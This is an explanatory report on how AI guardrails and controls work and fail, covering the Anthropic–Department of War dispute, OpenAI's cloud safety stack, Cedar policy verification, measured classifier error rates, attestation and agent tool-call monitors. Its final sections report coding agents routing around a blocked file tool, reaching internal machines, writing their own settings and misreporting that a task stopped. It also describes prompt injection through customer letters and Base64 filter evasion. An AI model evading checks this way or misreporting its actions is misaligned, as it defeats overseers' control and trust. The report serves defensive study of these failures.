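Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept its contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War), told the Department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. In March he formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", and the Department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic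 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts these events from a later court opinion.

The Department relied mainly on a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this episode was a misunderstanding. According to Lawfare, the government was also concerned that Anthropic had built undisclosed guardrails into its products that might endanger soldiers and civilians. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, made the broader argument that operational control belongs to the military, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported.

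Anthropic replied in court that once the model was in the Department's systems, it had no back door or remote "kill switch" and its staff couldn't log in to change or disable the model during an operation. It could supply updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider, AWS, and it couldn't see what military users typed, AI News reported in *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). It also argued that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

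If Anthropic's description is accurate, its two prohibitions were promises it had no technical means to enforce. It couldn't see a violation, so it couldn't block one, and would have struggled to prove one afterwards. Its only control inside the Department's systems was whatever refusals Claude had learned in training.

The courts split, partly because they applied different laws. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one of the Department's two designations, as Weinger reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). By then, neither side in that case disputed that Anthropic lacked access to a deployed model. The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, as Popular AI noted in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

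In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In response to the point about the kill switch, it noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department can't keep using an old version forever. Judge Henderson dissented because she read the law as covering deliberate subversion and deception, and thought it was never meant for a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely in *The D.C.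 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*.

Anthropic and the majority were to some extent talking about different powers, so both can be right. Anthropic denied that it could alter or stop a model already in use, while the majority was concerned with Anthropic's power over the next version. The Department could test a new version and reject it, but it would then have to keep using an aging model, and its tests might miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. Any company that depends on somebody else's model is in much the same position.

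### OpenAI's cloud agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department in late February 2026, around the deadline that Anthropic had refused to meet. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses that OpenAI rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. Yet the contract lets the Department use the models "for all lawful purposes", much the same wording that Anthropic had rejected.

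OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce because it runs the models. The Department can use them only through the cloud, with a "safety stack" of filters and other safeguards that OpenAI controls. OpenAI can run and update its own classifiers, and its staff with security clearances are involved in the work. By contrast, OpenAI says, some other AI companies removed safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies.

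Running the filter gives OpenAI an advantage because a filter, unlike a contract, can block a request. But OpenAI's classifiers can enforce a rule only when they can recognise a violation. In March, OpenAI and the Department added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. A request to find patterns in a list of phone records may look the same whether the phones belong to Americans or foreigners, and the intention behind it isn't in the text.

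OpenAI's argument about weapons is weaker. The company says fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself, which the agreement doesn't provide. That is true of a drone that must continue after losing its radio link, but a weapon with a working connection could receive instructions from a program that consults a model in the cloud. The contract forbids using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to these rules as they stand today, so a later change in policy would not loosen the limit.

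The agreement also lets OpenAI alter the guardrails by updating the classifiers, a power that Michael had objected to in Anthropic's case. The appeals court attributed Anthropic's exclusion to its refusal to accept a contract term that the Department considered essential, and OpenAI had accepted a similar one. The classifiers and the contract could still conflict. If a classifier blocks a request that the Department considers lawful, the request fails immediately, whatever the contract says, and any legal dispute would come later. If the classifier misses a forbidden use, OpenAI can rely only on the contract, which it says it could terminate.

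### Settings on the user's own computer

Who controls the machine also matters on a much smaller scale, with coding assistants that run on a developer's laptop, where they can read files and execute commands. A company can often install managed settings that override the developer's own, for example to keep the assistant out of a folder of customer records or to limit it to approved models.

The assistant reads these settings from the laptop and restricts itself accordingly. The laptop's operating system protects the settings, since it can prevent ordinary users from editing a file that belongs to the administrator. This protection is close to the reference monitor Anderson described, and it works well for the support worker, who has an ordinary account.

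Many software developers, however, have administrator rights on their laptops because they need to install tools every day. They can edit the settings file, replace the assistant with a modified copy that ignores the file, or install a different assistant. The company can use device-management software to restore the file every hour, but this leaves developers up to an hour between checks, and they may be able to stop that software too. An assistant that runs with a developer's rights may also be able to edit the file, which is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor AI agents.

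Managed settings are still useful against mistakes, since few developers will tamper with a file to save some trouble. For rules that matter more, the company should repeat the check on a machine that the developer doesn't control. A gateway can reject calls to unapproved models regardless of the laptop's settings, and the complaints database can deny developers access to real customer records. The company can't repeat the check elsewhere for a rule such as "never delete files outside the project folder", because the command runs entirely on the laptop. For that rule, the company has to take away the developer's administrator rights, run the assistant on a company server, or trust the developer.

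## Whether a guardrail can be verified

Protecting a guardrail from change also preserves its mistakes, which is one reason Anderson wanted a checkpoint small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Suppose a customer's card number reached a model despite the company's filter. The security office may never have switched on the check for card numbers, the filter may have processed the letter but missed the number, or the filter may not have run on that call. To rule out these failures, the company needs evidence that its settings are as intended, that the filter classifies text correctly, and that the filter ran on every call. At present, the company can get something close to mathematical proof about some of the settings, but only test results for the filter's accuracy, and usually just a log entry to show that the filter ran.

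### Proving what an access policy allows

Companies mostly test access rules with examples, such as whether Alice can open a particular document. An administrator may think of fifty examples, but the rules apply to millions of possible requests. Automated policy analysis covers all these requests by treating the rules as a mathematical formula.

In Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for writing access rules, a request succeeds only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing service. One long rule lets people view their own photos and lets anyone view PNG and JPEG files that aren't private. A developer splits it into three shorter rules: owners may view their photos, anyone may view PNG and JPEG files, and nobody may view private files. The new version allows less, because owners can no longer see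 their own private photos. This difference could be easy to miss when reading the rules or trying a handful of test requests, but the analysis reports it. The developer can restore owners' access by applying the exception for private files only to the rule about PNG and JPEG files.

In outline, the comparison takes three steps:

1. A compiler turns each version into a formula that is true for exactly the requests that version allows. Call the formulas old(q) and new(q), where q is a request.
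2. The tool asks whether any q makes old(q) true and new(q) false, and then whether any q does the reverse.
3. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, either finds such a request or establishes that none exists.

For the photo service, the solver can find an owner asking for a private photo. If it finds no request that one version allows and the other denies, the two versions are equivalent for every possible user and photo.

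These answers are reliable only if the compiler is correct, so AWS wrote it in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes proofs that the analysis is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the analysis finds no counterexample, none exists. Completeness means that every counterexample it reports is a real request that breaks the property being checked. Completeness took extra work because the solver reasons about infinitely many possible users and files, and sometimes returns an impossible situation. In one example, it returns a course category that belongs to itself, and another proved component has to turn this into a request that could actually occur. Work on the proofs exposed subtle bugs in the compiler during development. The analysis is fast enough for everyday use, taking less than 20 milliseconds to write each query and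 less than 40 to solve it. It found possible authoring mistakes in three of eight sample applications.

The proofs don't cover everything that has to work:

| Part | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The logic of Cedar, for example that a forbid rule overrides every permit rule | Proof in Lean |
| The translation of policies into formulas, and of the solver's answers into requests | Proof in Lean |
| The SMT solver | Trust |
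| The production program that decides real requests | Random tests against the Lean version |
| The facts in a request, such as who owns a photo | The application that supplies them |
| The choice of what to prove | The company's judgement |

*How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how AWS tests the production program, which it wrote in Rust, against the Lean version. AWS runs both on the same random inputs and looks for disagreements. Finding none is strong evidence that the two match, but not a proof. Engineers have also proved running code correct, as with the seL4 operating system kernel, but that takes much more work.

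The choice of what to prove is the hardest part to get right. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail for AI agents, with a proof that it allows an action only if a formal policy does. The guarantee holds as long as the guardrail receives accurate facts and every action passes through it. In simulated customer service conversations, agents without the guardrail took at least 33 actions that the formal policy forbids, and agents with it took none. But a language model acting as judge still found breaches of the original English policy in 5.6 percent of the guarded conversations, down from 9.7 percent without the guardrail. Some of these may be the judge's errors, but the formal policy also covers only the part of the English policy that a check on tools can enforce. Sankar and colleagues corrected its 45 rules by hand, and no proof in Lean can show that those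 rules capture what the English meant.

A content guardrail has far fewer settings than a large access policy, so an administrator can read most of them. It is harder to tell which guardrail applies to which account. According to AWS, the security office can look up an account's effective policy on Bedrock to see whether a lower-level policy has replaced the company's guardrail with a lax one. AWS also offers checks for ordinary access policies. A company could use one of these, "Check Access Not Granted", to look for roles that can delete a guardrail.

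None of this applies to the classifier. An administrator can read that the violence filter is set to "high", but has to test the filter to learn which messages it will block.

### Why nobody can analyse a classifier completely

Cedar's analysis requires every term in a rule to have an exact meaning, as "private" does for a photo. Nobody has such an exact definition of a violent message, or of a description that identifies a customer without naming her, so there is no formula to compare the classifier with. It is possible to prove properties of the classifier's arithmetic, but proving that it finds every customer record would first require an exact definition of a customer record.

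Size also makes verification difficult. Anderson thought an operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions was too large to test completely. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, comes in versions with about one billion and eight billion learned numbers, hardly any of which mean anything on their own. Testing every input is also infeasible, because even a 100-character message using only lower-case letters and spaces has 27¹⁰⁰ possible forms, or about 10¹⁴³.

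The remaining option is sampling, in which testers collect texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, run the filter on them and count the mistakes. The results depend heavily on which texts the testers collect, a problem separate from the theoretical limits on filtering.

### What the tests found

AWS advertises that Bedrock guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content, which may include images as well as text. This is the vendor's own figure, and "up to" makes it a best case. The announcement doesn't identify a test set or give a false positive rate. A detection rate means little without a false positive rate, because a filter that blocks everything would catch 100% of harmful content.

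*A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct outside comparison, but it comes from a Beijing company that sells a competing guardrail. The study used 1,018 texts from eight public collections of attacks and harmful requests. People relabelled each text, marking 852 that a guardrail should block and 166 that it should allow. Bedrock caught 87.2 percent of the harmful texts, close to AWS's figure, while Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught 83.9 percent and the company's own product caught 96.5 percent. Bedrock also blocked 17 of the 166 harmless texts. Ordinary office prompts should set off far fewer false alarms, because these harmless texts were unusually hard cases that came from collections of attacks and were only later judged harmless.

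Researchers have published both kinds of error for several open guardrail models too:

| Test | Guardrail | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: attacks and harmful requests | Bedrock | 87.2% | 10.2% |
| Li and colleagues: the same texts | Azure Content Safety | 83.9% | 14.5% |
| *TRACE*: prompts | PolyGuard-8B | 90.4% | 9.1% |
| *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*: clinical questions | Llama Guard | Over 98% | 6.4% |
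| *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*: clinical questions | ShieldGemma | Over 98% | 1.3% |
| Faulkner and colleagues: average of 13 collections | Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 41% | 10% |
| Faulkner and colleagues: the same collections | Qwen3Guard 8B | 54% | 7% |
| Faulkner and colleagues: the same collections | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 51% | 6% |

The lowest detection rates come from *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a Microsoft study whose collections range from plainly harmful requests to instructions hidden in documents. The clinical figures come from *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), which covers a single subject. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models at different points in a conversation. PolyGuard-8B was among the most balanced on prompts, but on the models' answers its F1 score, which combines detection with the share of alarms that are correct,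 was only 30 percent, so a company can't assume that a filter that works on input also works on output.

A good result on one subject also doesn't carry over to another. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 examples generated from over 150 real policy documents in fields such as finance, law and education. The smaller version of ShieldGemma, the classifier that caught over 98 percent of harmful clinical questions, caught none of the violations in finance or law, though the two teams may have set it up differently. Bedrock caught 80 percent of the violations in cybersecurity, 53 percent in finance and 33 percent in law. Azure Content Safety caught no more than about 13 percent in any field. Azure's low scores partly reflect its scope, since advice on insider trading, for example, falls outside its four harm categories. The scores still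 matter to a company whose rule is about insider trading.

Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ten moderation systems on 68 published conversations in which a chatbot had embarrassed or harmed the organization that ran it, and on corrected versions of those conversations. Their paper, *RealHarm*, reports a "significant gap" in protection. More than a third of the incidents they reviewed involved false information, which a filter for hate or violence is unlikely to detect. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the guardrails of several cloud platforms and found that input filters often misclassified harmless requests to review computer code as attacks.

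The company wants to know how often its filter is wrong about its own letters, but it may be unable to find out because privacy rules or contracts can forbid staff to read the prompts. Faulkner and colleagues point out that an operator then sees what the guardrail decides but not whether it was right. They tried asking a second model to judge each decision. For the weakest guardrail, trusting every decision was right 58 percent of the time, while the second model, given ten labelled examples, told right decisions from wrong ones 84 percent of the time. But for Qwen3Guard, the same method did better than trusting every decision in only six of the 13 collections. The second model is a classifier too, so someone also has to check how often it is wrong.

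### A million calls

When violations are rare, even a filter with good error rates can block more harmless calls than harmful ones. Suppose the company makes one million calls, of which 0.1 percent are harmful. The filter catches 88 percent of the harmful calls, as in AWS's best case, and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones. The 1 percent is an assumption, and it is fairly generous to the filter compared with the measured rates.

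| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Harmless calls | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

The filter blocks 10,870 calls, of which only 880, or about one in twelve, are harmful. In general, if p is the share of calls that are harmful, d the share of those that the filter catches and f the share of harmless calls that it blocks, the share of blocks that are correct is

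dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

The false positive rate, f, would have to fall to 0.09 percent for half of the blocks to be correct. At Llama Guard's rate of 6.4 percent on clinical questions, the company would wrongly block nearly 64,000 calls.

This problem is hard to see in test sets because most of their texts are harmful. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, 84 percent of the texts were harmful, so 98 percent of Bedrock's blocks were correct. If the same filter had the same error rates on the company's traffic, where 99.9 percent of the calls are harmless, nearly all of its blocks would be wrong.

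At one minute per call, a security analyst would need 181 hours to review every blocked call. The 120 harmful calls that got through are harder to find because the filter raises no alarm for them. The company can find them only by reading a sample of the calls that passed, and about one in 8,000 of those is harmful.

### Results that expire

AWS updates the models behind Bedrock's filters automatically, so the results of even a careful test go out of date. A numbered guardrail version fixes the administrator's settings, but not the models that apply them. Version 7 may block a letter in March and pass it in June, although nobody at the company has changed it. The updates will usually be improvements, since AWS makes them partly to deal with new attacks. But Kang and colleagues found that newer models in the same series sometimes covered more kinds of risk but did worse on the common ones.

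The company can keep a private set of labelled letters and run the filter on them every week. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the maker of a testing tool, recommends using the same labelled texts after every change to a template. On Bedrock the company also has to test even when it has changed nothing. To claim with 95 percent confidence that a filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of harmless letters, the company needs a set large enough for the filter to pass about 3,000 harmless letters without a mistake. Bedrock made 17 mistakes on 166 harmless texts, so its true error rate on texts of that kind could be from about 6 to 16 percent.

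One kind of Bedrock check resembles Cedar's analysis more than a classifier. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a feature that uses formal logic to compare a model's statements with a customer-defined policy and to explain why a statement is right or wrong. If the policy allows refunds for 30 days, for example, such a check could reject an answer that promises a refund after 45 days. The check still depends on a correct translation of the English sentence into logic. It is also meant to catch inaccurate answers, so it wouldn't do much to enforce the ban on customer records.

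The security office can't impose these checks because Bedrock doesn't support them in enforced guardrails. AWS still listed this limitation when central enforcement left preview in April 2026. A team can apparently use the checks in its own guardrail, but then it can also remove them. The company therefore can't use the part of Bedrock closest to Anderson's idea of verification for the rules it wants to make mandatory.

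### What a log entry proves

The filter protects only the calls it runs on, however accurate it is. According to AWS, Bedrock returns information about the enforced guardrail with its assessment of each call, so an application can record which guardrail handled a letter.

On Google Cloud, a normal answer is weaker evidence that screening ran. When Model Armor blocks a prompt sent to a Gemini model, the response contains a code that identifies Model Armor as the reason. The code is absent both when Model Armor finds nothing wrong and when the platform skips the screening. Promptfoo therefore warns that a successful response without a block "does not prove that screening ran". A company that tests its filter only with harmless prompts could get a perfect score with the filter switched off. It should also test prompts that the filter must block, although a block shows only that the filter was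 working at that moment.

The company can tell a clean call from an unscreened one only if it turns on Google's logging or has its application send each text to Model Armor directly. Model Armor's reply to a direct request shows separately whether a filter found a match and whether it ran successfully. Promptfoo advises treating a partial or failed run as indeterminate. Software that records only "blocked" and "not blocked" would count such a run as clean.

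A log entry is also only as trustworthy as the program that wrote it and the people who can edit it. For its own use, the company can reasonably rely on a log in an account that its Bedrock administrators can't alter. But if it promises customers that a filter removes their card numbers before their letters reach any model, they have to trust the company, because a log it could have written afterwards is weak evidence.

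### Proof from the hardware

Some processors and cloud platforms can produce evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. They run a program in an enclave, an isolated area that even the machine's administrator can't read or modify, and sign a statement about which program is running. This is called remote attestation. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used it to show a user that a particular guardrail had handled a particular response:

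1. When the enclave starts, the platform computes a hash of the program inside it. A hash is a short fingerprint, and changing a single line of the program changes it.
2. The program runs the agent and the guardrail on the user's prompt, then computes another hash from the prompt and the response.
3. The platform signs a document containing both hashes, with a key that the operator can't reach.
4. The user checks the signature, compares the program's hash with that of the published source code, and recomputes the hash of the prompt and response.

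If everything matches, the published program produced that response to that prompt. Jin and colleagues tried changing the guardrail's code, the signed document and the response, and the user's check detected the change every time.

The prototype ran on AWS. Generating responses and running the guardrail took 25 to 38 percent longer inside an enclave than outside, and signing each document added about 100 milliseconds. A chatbot's users would probably tolerate these delays. The enclave server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the very small server it was compared with, but the difference was only about 18 cents, from one cent to 19. The prototype needed the larger server because the whole program has to fit in the enclave's memory.

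The user still has to trust AWS to compute the hash correctly and protect the signing key. In the experiments, the program in the enclave sent each text to an outside service that ran Llama Guard, so the attestation covered the program but not the classifier. A flaw in the program might also let the agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail without changing the hash.

Even perfect attestation doesn't make the filter more accurate. Llama Guard caught only 54 percent of the unsafe texts in these tests. A dishonest developer can also study the published guardrail until he finds a way past it, and then present a genuine proof that it ran. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise their system as proof of safety. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which applies enclaves to the gateways that forward model calls, describes this limit as "code identity, not benignity".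 The hash is useful only if somebody has audited the source code and others can rebuild exactly the same program from it.

Jin and colleagues describe a 2025 prototype called attestable audits, which shows that the model a user is talking to has passed a given set of security tests. Another prototype, *KNOX* (2026), signs each model call, policy decision and forced stop. It also ties the policy to the prompt and regulations it was derived from, so that nobody can swap in a more permissive policy later. KNOX therefore links evidence about the settings to evidence about the call, which an ordinary log rarely does.

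All of these systems require trust in the hardware maker. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence depends on how well the enclave works, how current the list of expected hashes is, and how much one trusts the vendor's signing system. AWS also doesn't publish the classifiers behind Bedrock's filters, so a hash of their code wouldn't show customers what it does. The hash would still show when the code had changed, so customers would know when to repeat their tests.

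### Whether good odds are enough

The company may not need Anderson's kind of assurance, since it already accepts other measured risks, such as fire and fraud. If it knows that the filter misses 12 percent of customer records, it can work out how many letters will get through and decide whether that is acceptable. This approach works well for letters that people paste carelessly, provided that the company measures the rate on its own letters and keeps measuring.

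The arithmetic gets harder when several uncertain checks apply to one action. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, most of them at Google, developed a method for this in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026). In their example, an agent removes confidential material from file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to an outsider. A classifier estimates a 90 percent chance that A is sensitive and a 20 percent chance that B is. The removal tool fails 10 percent of the time.

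If the three events are independent, the chance that A's secrets survive is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that the merged file contains secrets from either source is then

0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272.

But the events may not be independent. In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is sensitive, so A's secrets survive 10 percent of the time, and B is harmless on all of those occasions. The two risks then never overlap, and the total risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the company blocks any action with a risk of 30 percent or more, it would block the file under the worst-case calculation but allow it under the one that assumes independence.

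The difference can be much larger if the agent runs the removal tool twice to be safe. If the two runs failed independently, the chance of failure would drop from 10 percent to 1 percent. But if the tool doesn't recognise the company's customer numbers, it will miss them both times, and the chance will still be 10 percent. Assuming independence would also overstate the benefit of adding a second filter built on the same classifier.

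Calculating the worst case exactly requires considering every combination of events, and each new event doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster calculation that may overstate the worst case but never understates it. It took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average for typical agent tasks. It also blocked every task whose worst-case risk was over the limit, while a simulation that assumed the events were independent caught between 60 and 92 percent of them. These figures show that the faster calculation agrees with the exact one on small tasks with randomly chosen failure rates, but they don't measure real leaks.

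The calculation also assumes that attackers can't affect how often the checks fail. Solko-Breslin and colleagues state this assumption and leave it to others to justify. It is a large assumption, because a failure rate describes only the texts that the testers used. An attacker who learns that Model Armor doesn't inspect Base64 can encode every letter he sends, and the 12 percent miss rate then doesn't apply to him. Kang and colleagues found that all the guardrails they tested were vulnerable to attacks that a program had refined against them. Statistical assurance is therefore adequate for accidents, but for the ban on weapons advice the company would need a bound that holds against even the most capable attacker, and nobody has such a bound for a classifier.

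A monitor can block a long task even when there is no attacker. If an agent merges 100 files, each with a 1 percent chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive is 63 percent if the files are independent, and 100 percent in the worst case. Using the worst case is correct when nothing is known about how the files are related, but a monitor that does so will block the agent even if every file is harmless. The company could have a person approve such actions instead. Solko-Breslin and colleagues consider this for cases where the calculation becomes too slow, but warn that people tire of approving actions.

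## Monitors for the actions of AI agents

A chatbot can usually leak a customer record only by including it in an answer. An AI agent can also call tools, which are other software that acts on its instructions, so it can email the record, copy it to a shared folder or write a program that does either. A filter that checks only prompts and answers may miss these leaks. For example, "Please find the summary attached" is harmless text, but whether the email breaks company rules depends on the attachment and the recipient. Similarly, the text of a command to delete a folder may not show whether the folder holds old drafts or the only copy of the complaints archive.

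Agents also bring back Anderson's malicious user in a new form. Suppose the support worker has an agent that reads complaints, issues refunds and replies to customers. A letter could include an instruction to forward the last ten complaints to an outside address. The support worker is honest and the letter writer has no account on the company's systems, but the agent may follow the instruction with the support worker's permissions. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy.

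An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Hempel and colleagues point to recent incidents in which agents compromised computer systems far outside their tasks. The company therefore has to treat the agent as an untrusted subject, separate from the person it works for. The checkpoint can't rely on the agent's own explanation for an action.

### One tool call

AWS sells a checkpoint for agents called AgentCore Gateway, which sits between an agent and its tools. Since March 2026, companies have been able to attach policies to it without changing the agent's code, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The policies are in Cedar, the access-rule language that AWS analyses with formal proofs. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, only a user called John may process refunds, and each refund may be "$500 or less". If the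 support worker is John and a customer wants $450 back, the call goes like this:

1. The model proposes the refund. It cannot pay anyone itself, so it produces text that names the refund tool and the amount.
2. The harness, the ordinary program that runs the model and its tools, turns this text into a request and sends it to the gateway with John's identity.
3. The gateway compares the user, the tool and the amount with the policy. This policy doesn't need a language model to interpret it, and the agent's reasons make no difference.
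4. If a rule permits the request, the gateway passes it to the refund tool, which pays the customer. Otherwise the gateway refuses. Once a company attaches a policy, the gateway blocks everything that no rule permits, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.
5. The result or the refusal goes back to the model as text, and the model chooses its next step.

The decision in step 3 has to cover the exact action that runs in step 4. Wu and colleagues point out that the final action can differ from the approved plan, for example in its amount or recipient. Their design ties each permission to one fully specified action and lets the agent use it once. They tested the single-use limit by making 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission, and exactly one attempt succeeded in each of 100 runs.

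AWS's sample policy permits refunds below $500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500, which the English rule allows. This small mistake is on the safe side, and a customer complaint would probably reveal it soon. Companies can also write a policy in English and have AWS convert it to Cedar, but somebody should check the result for similar mistakes.

The gateway checks only the tool traffic that goes through it, although AWS describes it as a checkpoint that "the LLM can't circumvent". An agent that also has a password for the refund system can issue refunds without going through the gateway. The gateway can also be set to a mode called LOG_ONLY, which, according to AWS's *API GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*, records whether the policy would have allowed each call but doesn't block any. This is useful for testing a new policy, but someone has to turn enforcement on afterwards.

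In June 2026 AWS let these policies use Bedrock guardrails as well, according to Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026). The company could then combine an exact limit on the amount with a classifier's estimate of whether the text is harmful, though this would not reduce the classifier's error rate.

### Rules inside the prompt

The cheapest way to limit refunds is to write "Never refund more than $500" in the agent's system prompt. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li and colleagues judged this and ten other defences by Anderson's three requirements:

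| Defence | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Marks in the prompt that label outside text as data | No | No | No |
| Training the model to rank its instructions or separate them from data (two defences) | Partly | No | No |
| Code that intercepts tool calls, information-flow tracking, limits on the agent's tools, and proactive monitoring (four defences) | Yes | Yes | Partly |
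| Constraint languages and formal policies (two defences) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sandbox around the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A rule in the prompt does not guarantee a check on every refund, because the model may not follow it. The rule isn't tamper-proof, because the customer's letter reaches the model in the same input and may override it. Nobody can verify the rule, since its effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour people cannot inspect. Better wording or more training may make the model follow the rule more often, but the letter would still be in the same input and could still override it.

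These grades are judgements about designs, not measurements. "Always invoked" means a defence can cover every action on the path where it is installed, though a real product may leave other paths open. The sandbox gets full marks partly because keeping an agent inside one folder is easier than deciding whether a customer deserves a refund, which a sandbox can't do.

A rule in the prompt is still useful alongside an outside check. An agent whose prompt states the refund limit will propose fewer refunds that the gateway rejects, so it will waste less of the support worker's time.

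The audit is part of a larger comparison between coding agents and operating systems. Li and colleagues argue that whatever a coding agent's model produces runs, by default, with all of the user's authority. They searched agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks. Only 11 worked in essentially the same way, and 65 were missing. Most of the missing mechanisms were protections, such as resource limits and logs that the logged program cannot change. The researchers tested 25 of the mechanisms, but most of their verdicts rest on documents and argument.

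### Thirteen experiments on coding agents

The tests used three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each ran in a fresh container, an isolated environment with no route to the internet. All three used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, so differences between them came from the software around the model. Li and colleagues tested each agent with its default permissions, in a mode for editing files, and in a "bypass" mode with the fewest restrictions.

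In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which showed what the harness would block regardless of the model's behavior. In others, the model chose its own actions, usually in five runs per test. Five results out of five are consistent with a true rate as low as 57 percent, so the researchers report only that they found no exceptions. They judged each result by inspecting the container because the agents' messages were unreliable. For example, one tool reported deleting something after the harness had refused the command.

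#### Checks that cover one tool

In the first experiment, each agent's task was to write a file outside its project folder. In bypass mode, only Gemini CLI's file tool blocked the write. Gemini CLI's tool for running commands didn't make the same check. With the real model, the agent wrote the file through that second tool in all five runs, four times after the file tool had blocked it. Nobody had told the model to evade anything.

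In the two stricter modes, Codex CLI's sandbox, enforced by the operating system, and Claude Code's requests for user approval both held.

Access to other machines followed the same pattern. The web-page tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the destination, but commands run by any of the three agents could reach an internal machine. The real model did this in five of five runs with Codex CLI and one of five with Gemini CLI. It made no attempt with Claude Code, but nothing would have stopped it.

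All three agents could also write to their own settings files in bypass mode, and Gemini CLI could do so in file-editing mode too. Li and colleagues didn't show that the software would then adopt the new settings. Even so, a company that limits an agent through a settings file should store that file where the agent can't write.

#### Models that judge other models' actions

Claude Code and Codex CLI can each require a second model's approval before an action runs. Li and colleagues tested both monitors on five kinds of failure: a malformed reply, an empty reply, an error, a dropped connection and no reply for 100 seconds. Both monitors failed closed in all ten combinations, blocking the action after one to three minutes of retries. By contrast, calls go through when Google's and Microsoft's content filters can't run.

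When the monitors were working, they rarely refused harmless actions. Codex CLI's monitor approved all 30, and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15. Claude Code's monitor misclassified the other, which was work on a test file, as "irreversible local destruction", and returned a message that the agent could try another tool. Each of its checks used 30,000 to 180,000 input tokens, compared with about 6,000 for Codex CLI's.

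Both monitors read text that the agent controls, so an agent influenced by a malicious letter could try to persuade them. Codex CLI's monitor also reads the agent's justification for the action and stores its verdict in a file that the agent can write to. The researchers deliberately did not try to persuade either monitor to approve anything harmful, so the ten blocked actions are good evidence about outages but not about persuasion.

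#### The other nine experiments

| What the experiment tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Notes that an agent keeps for itself | All three agents loaded them as instructions in later sessions |
| Resuming an old session | The permission mode did not carry over; in Claude Code a scheduled task survived but did not run |
| A file that changes between reading and writing | Only Claude Code's own file tool checked for this; the real model kept the other person's change in all 69 valid runs |
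| A false date | The agents ignored it in a note in all 30 runs, but believed it from a tool in all 15 |
| The agent's record of its session | Two agents could rewrite theirs; all three accepted a forged entry as a message from the user |
| Web pages after the task ended | Their content stayed in the session record in all 15 runs |
| Isolation for opening untrusted files | No agent had a separate process dedicated to this |
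| Stopping tasks and creating sub-agents | Claude Code reported that a task had stopped while it kept running; sub-agents had the same write access as their parents in all 45 runs |
| Memory limits and stored secrets | No agent showed a memory limit; programs of the same user could read each other's secrets |

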